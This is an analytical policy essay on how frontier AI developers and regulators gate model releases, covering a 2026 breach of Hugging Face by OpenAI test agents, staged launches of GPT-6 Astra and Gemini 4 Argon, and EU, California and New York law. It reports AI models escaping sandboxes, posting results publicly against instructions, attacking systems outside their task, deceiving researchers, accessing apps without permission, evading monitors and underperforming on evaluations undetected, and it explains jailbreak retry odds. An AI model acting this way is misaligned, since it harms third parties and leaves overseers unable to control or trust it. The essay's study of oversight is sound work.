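OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request, testers learn how well the classifier works but not what the model could have done. An attacker may find a way past the classifier, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without it. A company that tested only protected models could badly underestimate the danger and make its release conditions too lax. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss and trained away the model's refusals to see how dangerous it could become.

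This defence covers safeguards that change what the model does, including Codex's standing instructions, but not a better sandbox or a monitor that only observes. OpenAI later built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in a simulated environment, and kept its safeguards in "observation-only mode". GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra, OpenAI's next model, never did. OpenAI could therefore monitor the models without interfering with the behaviour it was measuring.

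Monitoring a hacking test is hard because the model is supposed to be hacking, so the monitor has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. The computing power for monitoring also costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Someone also has to be willing to stop the test, even if that means losing days of results. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under that rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would have had to justify continuing the test.

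OpenAI could also have removed much of the incentive to cheat by dropping impossible tasks from the test, or by letting agents report them and stop, without weakening the test's measurements. The company is now training its models to report such tasks and stop.

### Earlier warnings about danger before release

METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing just before release comes too late for some risks. Before then, thieves could steal a powerful model, employees could misuse it, or the model could act against its developer's wishes. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, raised related concerns that year in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, particularly that companies could lose control of their best models while using them to speed up their own AI research, and that outsiders might not notice.

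Existing safety frameworks covered these risks unevenly. Google's rules on misuse do little about harm from a model that nobody is misusing. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development at the "Critical" level, which none of its models had reached before Astra. The Hugging Face breach involved no thief or malicious employee, and it happened during testing, before most of the company's staff could use the research model.

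Other incidents suggest that the breach was not a freak event, though OpenAI has reported none as serious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives new details of the earlier episode in which the company paused staff access to a long-running model. In one internal test, the model had instructions to share its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already copied the method and used it to set new records on the same public benchmark. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

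Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped their sandboxes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the problem extends beyond one company's badly configured test, but not how often it occurs.

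### Moving the gate inside the company

OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. It encrypted the model's weights and barred its researchers from using them. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for the public within hours of a government order, but OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to find every running copy of models that only its own staff used. OpenAI is now building tools to stop tests across the whole company at once.

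OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved the isolation of its research systems. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one with Mythos 5 in a British government test (Fortune, 2026). Both pauses delayed models that the companies wanted to sell, but each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

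OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every internal use with tools, and OpenAI applies similar monitoring to customers' use. It has also added "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models (*Safety overview*, 2026), so staff may not use such a model until it has been tested on whether it respects limits and stays within its task.

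This is a release gate placed earlier, with much the same advantages as one before launch. It also covers research models that the company will never sell.

But an alignment test requires running the model, and the breach happened during a test. Such a gate also would not have prevented the first unauthorised messages and internet access in May, because those happened during training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that agents probed more often as one training run went on. A finished model may therefore have already learned the behaviour the gate is meant to detect by the time it is tested.

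OpenAI therefore needs strong isolation and monitoring from the start of training, and it plans to extend its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. But monitoring may become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not tried to hide their reasoning.

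## GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon: release in stages

On 7 August 2026, less than four weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would slow the release of Astra, its next flagship model. Astra had played no part in the breach, but early tests suggested it might be good enough at hacking to need much stronger safeguards. OpenAI released it in September to a limited group of customers, under controls that keep operating while people use it. At the end of that month, it withheld an updated version altogether, and Google released its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to security specialists first. These decisions are the best recent evidence that a release gate can change what a company does, although the gates now depend heavily on what the developer can do after release.

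### The August delay

OpenAI appears to be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April by keeping it from the public, while OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. It had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long it delayed the release.

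According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, days before OpenAI said on 18 August that it was pausing some model work. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to look careful and to keep releasing models.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

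Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

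OpenAI's framework allowed it to release a Critical model only if it first had safeguards against severe harm. The company considered two ways such harm could happen. A malicious customer could use Astra to attack somebody, or Astra could attack somebody without being told to, as the agents in July had done. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It therefore approved Astra with a set of controls that it would have to keep running.

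### The controls attached to the release

OpenAI's own staff were the first users of Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before the model became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any internal work that did not yet meet the new security and monitoring rules.

On 3 September OpenAI launched Astra to customers in Daybreak, its cyber defence access programme. A select group of other customers came next, then ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, because the early users were businesses that could use the time to fix flaws in their systems.

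OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Astra refused such work for everyone else. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, which gives defenders more of the model's hacking ability.

Astra's refusals also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of security questions that could serve either attack or defence when they come from accounts the company considers higher risk. OpenAI also uses more context when monitoring these accounts, which helps it catch harmful projects whose individual messages look innocent. Someone testing Astra through an ordinary account before release would not have seen this stricter behaviour. OpenAI has to keep judging which customers are risky for as long as it serves the model, and a security researcher it misjudges will get a less useful product.

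OpenAI also monitors the model itself. Whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, classifiers check its reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing something unauthorised, and they can stop the task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. Through the API, the task stops, presumably because there is often nobody available to review the action.

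An automatic stop can cut the time between a fault and its correction from days to moments if the classifiers detect the fault. That would have made a great difference in July. But automatic stops also interrupt customers more often. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security, and said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce these interruptions. As with Fable 5, such adjustments can change the conditions that made the release acceptable.

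### What a 91.5% refusal rate is worth

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. According to its system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

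A 91.5% refusal rate would be a poor defence by itself, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be about 51% (1 − 0.915⁸). Against GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be about 65% after two attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal. These prompts were also much harder to resist than ordinary traffic.

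But an attacker who has to try eight times also gives OpenAI eight chances to notice. The system card's jailbreak tests measure the model alone, without the classifiers that might block a harmful answer or the monitoring that might flag the account. Better refusals make account monitoring more effective by forcing attackers to try more often, and an imperfect refusal rate is more tolerable when accounts are monitored. Someone who had downloaded the weights could make unlimited attempts.

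### Reasoning that reveals less

Astra's reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and OpenAI admitted on launch day that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when told to, and it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

This is a problem for a release that depends partly on monitoring, and equally for the gate, because a test of dangerous capabilities before release assumes that the model performs as well as it can. If a future model hid its abilities and its developer could not tell, the developer might set the wrong conditions for release and then fail to see the consequences.

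OpenAI says in its defence that Astra evaded monitoring mainly when testers told it to, and that it otherwise respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model could also receive fewer flags by revealing less in its reasoning, but Astra did better in tests of its actions too. For example, it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

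Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to expand on the limitations of this evidence. The added cautions are sensible but would have been more useful on launch day. OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra would be reliable in every setting. It advised readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and evidence about whether the model can tell that it is in a test.

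### GPT-6.1 Astra fails the test

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The update was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, including by accessing apps without permission. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) gives these details, based on a Wall Street Journal report.

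OpenAI could instead have offered GPT-6.1 Astra to a few customers under a monitor it had just built, which could stop unauthorised actions by an Astra model in the middle of a task. It had better means of controlling a served model than ever before, and it still chose not to rely on them. Of all the cases since 2019, this is probably the best evidence for deciding before release.

The nature of the faults helps explain the choice. Users and monitors can correct an agent only if they know what it has done, and this model had tried to mislead its supervisors. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that its monitoring could not replace good alignment, and that it wanted future models to behave well enough never to trigger the monitor. Releasing a model that it expected to trigger the monitor often would have made monitoring the main safeguard instead of a backup to alignment.

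The decision also differs from the one OpenAI made about its GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI released that update with favourable test results, despite some testers' unease, whereas this time the tests had revealed the problem.

Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from outside experts, who welcomed the decision but wanted more than the company's own assurances. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. He was particularly worried about groups of agents, because testing each agent alone may not predict how they will behave together.

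Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, called for independent oversight of such decisions. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove its cause. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, thought that talk of slowing down was beside the point and that governments needed to set enforceable limits.

OpenAI also gave up less by withholding the model than it might appear. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Sol within the same few days, as Schenck (2026) mentioned in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The company was therefore preparing an older model for more independent work just after rejecting a new one over its conduct when working independently.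 That may be reasonable, since GPT-6 Astra had done well in tests of whether it respects limits. But an always-on product can raise the risk as much as a better model can, and a gate that applies only to new models would not cover it.

By November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked first that month in a robot-control test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI had therefore skipped a version and was less than two months behind its October plan. Barez's warning applies to whatever the company changed between the two versions. To show that it had solved the problem, OpenAI would need evidence from situations unlike the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

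### Argon goes to defenders first

Two days after OpenAI confirmed its decision, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and limited outside access to members of its Fairwind Program. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that capabilities at this level required "a phased approach". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that Google was still strengthening its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons development. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon.

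Google had opened Fairwind on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra, with a smaller model built for security work. Within four weeks more than 650 organisations had joined, over three times as many as Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing by June. The programme favours organisations such as governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the rules. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may simulate attacks, take software apart and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research, and they may not share or resell access.

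The members take on some of the continuing control. Each must let only its own security teams use the model, require phishing-resistant logins, and track which employees use the model and how. A hospital knows its own staff better than Google does, so this arrangement makes sense. But Google then depends on 650 organisations to enforce its rules, and a criminal who takes over an account at any one of them gets a model with very few restrictions.

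| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| First outside users | Daybreak customers, 3 September | Fairwind members, 30 September |
| Planned next | A select group of customers, then paying ChatGPT users | Paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers |
| Access for cyber defenders | Advanced functions for a few testers, then through Daybreak Blue | A version with the cyber guardrails removed |
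| If the model exceeds its task | A monitor stops it, or asks the user to review the action | A monitor can stop it |

Both companies gave the most dangerous version to the smallest group and planned to give a safer version to everyone else. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI gave the public the weakest GPT-2 first. Starting with a small group of defenders gives them a head start, which is valuable when they can use the time to repair software, but it does much less to show whether the public version will be safe. Fairwind members had no cyber guardrails to get around, so their use of Argon could not show how well the public version's guardrails would resist an attacker. Vetted security teams are also the least likely to try to get around guardrails. A developer can use a limited stage to learn about the model's abilities, its accidents and the number of false alarms, but it still needs testers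 to attack the public version to get evidence about deliberate misuse.

Google gave no date for a general launch when it announced Argon, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. It said it would widen access once the model was robust enough. On 13 October, thirteen days after the announcement, it opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

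Google may have finished its safeguards in that time, since it had presumably been working on them for months. But it also had good reason to hurry, as a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described the launch as an attempt to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Only Google could judge whether the "robust enough" condition was met. Stages are more convincing as safeguards if the developer says beforehand what result would stop it from moving to the next one. Google had not done this, and neither had OpenAI for Astra's later stages.

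Google's safety case for Argon also relies on continuing control. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring after launch, action against accounts and the Fairwind Program among the safety and security measures, along with the model's training.

### METR's doubts about monitoring

If monitoring worked well enough, a developer could release models earlier and deal with problems as they appeared. METR, which had studied the Hugging Face agents, published a test of that idea on 20 October. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions.

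METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In August Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were solid. METR's review supports the conclusion that the risk was low but gives much less support to the claim that the safety measures were solid.

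The distinction matters for release decisions because developers can rely on limited capability for safety only until their models become more capable. A developer that knows its model cannot cause a catastrophe can serve it with mediocre monitoring. Once a new model can cause one, the safety argument depends entirely on that same monitoring, and METR doubted that Anthropic's was ready for that. A capability test before release is the natural way to recognise when that point arrives, ideally before outsiders get the model, whatever controls come afterwards.

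The review covers only Anthropic, and only models that act against their developer's wishes. Anthropic's record of catching spies and distillers is more relevant to misuse by customers. OpenAI's new monitor, by contrast, can stop a task by itself, but OpenAI modelled it on internal monitors that it had reported Astra could sometimes evade. Google's monitors also read a model's written reasoning. All three companies would need better evidence before they could treat monitoring as a reason to release a model they would otherwise hold back.

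METR's work also supports continuous review based on periodic risk reports. Anthropic publishes these reports every few months, so an outsider could examine the company's position in July without waiting for a launch. A review required only at release would not have produced a report between models.

### How binding is a gate that a company sets for itself?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, citing competition from less careful developers. No outsider had to approve the change, and nobody could have enforced the promise.

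Anthropic continued to show restraint after its promise ended. Two months later, it kept Mythos Preview from the public, and it has since paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in testing. OpenAI delayed Astra under a framework that lets its chief executive accept any remaining risk. Neither company was under an obligation that it could not have escaped, so their written commitments are a poor guide to what either would do.

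OpenAI's framework probably made some difference. The company had defined "Critical" long before it had a model near that level, when nobody knew which product the definition would delay. When Astra's results came in, staff who wanted to postpone the launch could cite a rule instead of persuading colleagues that the model felt dangerous, as some GPT-4o testers had tried to do. To launch without stronger safeguards, OpenAI would have had to explain publicly why its own definition no longer applied.

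A public rule can impose that embarrassment, but embarrassment may matter little next to a large commercial loss. The gates of 2026 have not been tested against such a loss. OpenAI released Astra within a month of announcing the delay, and it had other models to sell when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's argument about competition concerns a harder case, in which a company holds back its best model for a year while rivals sell something equivalent. OpenAI's short delays show that a company can wait for some weeks, but not that it would keep waiting while its customers left.

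Independent oversight of the kind Barez proposed would help with part of this problem. An outside evaluator could check whether a model had met a company's conditions. METR's review is a good example of why access matters, because the evidence Anthropic had withheld changed METR's view of the company's monitoring. But Barez also worried that companies might use such arrangements to shape regulation for their own benefit, and an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation can only report what it finds. METR could publish its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, but it could not make the company improve it or hold back the next model until it did.

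## What counts as release in law

Legislators can bind a company that could otherwise rewrite its own promises, but they first have to define the event that triggers a duty. The European Union, California and New York all tie duties to release and impose more afterwards. They differ most in how they treat changes to a model already in use. The US federal government has no comparable law and relies mainly on developers' cooperation.

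### One release, many versions: the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

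The EU AI Act's term for release is "placing on the market". A company does this when it first supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list opening an API as one example, along with offering a download, building the model into a chatbot, and copying it onto a customer's own machines.

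The definition therefore treats offering API access and publishing weights alike. If European customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API on 23 October, Moonshot placed the model on the market that day. Publishing the weights twelve days later did not place it on the market again, although that was the step nobody could reverse.

Purely internal use can also count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that screened job applicants in Europe with an unreleased model would probably have placed that model on the market. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is doubtful whether the Act covers the research model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach, since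 OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale.

The Commission defines a model broadly. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the initial training on huge amounts of data, and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. On this reading, GPT-4o remained one model through its five major updates. A successor built from the same pre-training run could also be the same model in law, even if the company sold it under a new name.

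A provider places each model on the market only once, so later updates would not be covered if every duty applied only at that moment. The Act avoids this by requiring providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. Some duties also start before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting to pass the computing threshold, which can be before training begins.

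The Commission applies a different test when someone else modifies the model. That person becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power spent on training the original. This spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for their own work, but it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly raised the risk, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

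### What the Code of Practice requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the practical detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed.

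Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must have a safety framework and fully assess the model's systemic risks. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria, with a margin for error. By launch day it must also send a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office may allow a short delay in the report if it gets an interim one. The office reads the report, but the launch does not require its approval.

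The company still operates this release gate itself, but as a signatory it must write down the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer be valid. A regulator can then hold the company to those conditions.

After release, the signatory must monitor the model, including in its own products. It can collect users' feedback, pay people who find faults, or analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already shown to be safe. The signatory sets the criteria for choosing evaluators but must publish them, and it may not retaliate over unwelcome findings. METR had to rely on an invitation to study the Hugging Face agents.

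The rule on changes matters most for served models. A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for acceptable risk "has been materially undermined". The Code lists further training, additional tools and more computing power per answer as possible causes. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of final internal approval.

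It is less clear that this rule would have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update. The Code covers changes in a model's "propensities", or how it tends to behave, and includes public mental health among the risks that providers should consider. But mental health is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), so OpenAI would first have had to recognise excessive flattery as a systemic risk.

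Even if nothing has gone wrong, signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model already shown to be safe. Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
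|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July, so a signatory in its position would have had until 25 July to report it. Such a deadline speeds up the warning to others but not the detection of the attack.

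### What the AI Office can enforce now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

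The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This process is a more predictable way to shut off a model than the export-control letter that suspended Fable 5. But an order to recall a model would achieve little if the provider had already published the weights.

### California makes the company's own framework binding

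California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model can therefore come under the law after release, if further training takes its total above 10²⁶ operations.

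A developer must publish a transparency report at or before the deployment of a new or substantially modified model, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, so a launch limited to selected customers counts. The law exempts access given mainly so that outsiders can help develop or evaluate the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in their reports their catastrophic risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played.

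California requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but no official has to approve the release. If the framework says that a model may not launch without certain safeguards, launching it anyway breaks the law and carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The company may change the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its promise to pause, but ignoring the promise while it was in force would have broken the law.

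ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 leaves out several requirements of SB 1047, an earlier bill that did not become law. The omitted requirements include annual outside audits, safety procedures before training, and the ability to shut a model down completely. Many developers of served models keep that ability anyway.

SB 53 covers internal use more directly than the EU's definition of release does. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. If OpenAI's research model was above the computing threshold, it would not have been exempt just because it had no public version.

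The incident rule is narrower because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires injury, death or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of private code from Hugging Face might not have qualified, although it would have been a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code.

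### New York follows with a shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It now closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a developer based elsewhere cannot avoid it by keeping its servers out of the state.

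The amendment also defines large developers by revenue instead of by the computing power they use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is easier to check, but a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models and sells nothing could avoid the extra duties.

New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. But according to Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that investigates slowly could therefore report much later than three days after the first signs of trouble.

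A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The department has broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could use that power to clarify what the law requires when a developer changes a model already in service.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

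The federal government tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, including those made in May 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence, and they may release a model without taking part in the scheme.

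The scheme's window comes before the first limited release, which suits companies' habit of giving their most capable models to selected partners first. If officials had to wait for the public launch, hundreds of organisations might already be using the model. But the window closes too early to cover safeguards a company adds while the partners are using the model, or changes it makes after the public launch.

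Thirty days is long enough to find an obvious fault, but government testing before launch did not prevent the later bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The government responded by requiring a licence under export law, ten days after an executive order that did not require one. Developers therefore face a voluntary federal process before release and possibly an improvised, compulsory one afterwards.

### One model, three changes

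Suppose a large developer serves a model in the EU, California and New York in early 2027. The model is above both computing thresholds, and the developer has signed the EU's Code. In January the developer trains the same base model further and releases a new version that is noticeably better at finding software flaws. In February it loosens the classifier that blocks hacking requests, because programmers have complained about false alarms. In March it gives the model a tool for running commands on customers' computers without asking each time.

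| Change | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Federal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: new version | Full assessment and updated report before launch, if the gain is material | Transparency report by launch, if the version is "substantially modified" | The developer may offer early access |
| February: looser classifier | The same, if the case for safety depended on the classifier | Probably no new report, but the company must still follow its framework | No duty |
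| March: new tool | The same, if the tool materially changes what the model can do | Unclear | No duty |

In the EU, the January version does not count as a new placing on the market, because it comes from the same pre-training run. If the company had trained a new base model, it would have had to notify the Commission and prepare a separate case for release. But the January version's better hacking skills probably undermine the old safety case, so the company must finish its new assessment before customers get the version. In California and New York, the company must publish a transparency report if the change is substantial, which this one probably is.

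The February change leaves the weights untouched, but it could raise the risk more than the new version did, because someone who was blocked in January may now get an answer. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. If a signatory's original argument relied on the stricter classifier, the signatory should therefore assess the looser one before using it. It would not need this assessment if the change had only removed false alarms and attackers gained nothing.

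SB 53 fits this change less well. A classifier is a separate model, so loosening it hardly produces a modified version of the main one. The company's framework matters more. If the company promised a certain level of protection against hacking requests in its framework, it must maintain that level or publish a revision. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", the law may require nothing new.

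The Code lists additional tools as a possible reason to update the report, and a tool that runs unsupervised commands on customers' computers would be hard to dismiss as minor. Under SB 53, the answer depends on the meaning of "substantially modified", which the law does not define. An older California law on training data requires developers to post documentation before they make a system or a substantial modification publicly available, according to the summary of existing rules in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. That older law defines substantial modification broadly, to include any update that materially changes how a service functions or performs. The March tool would probably meet that definition, but SB 53 does not adopt it.

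The company might also judge each change too small to matter, even though greater skill, weaker filtering and direct access to computers together make the model clearly more dangerous than it was in December. The Code reduces this problem by requiring lighter tests at set points and, if a leading model has changed, an updated report at least every six months. California requires a yearly review of the framework, but that review might not happen until long after March.

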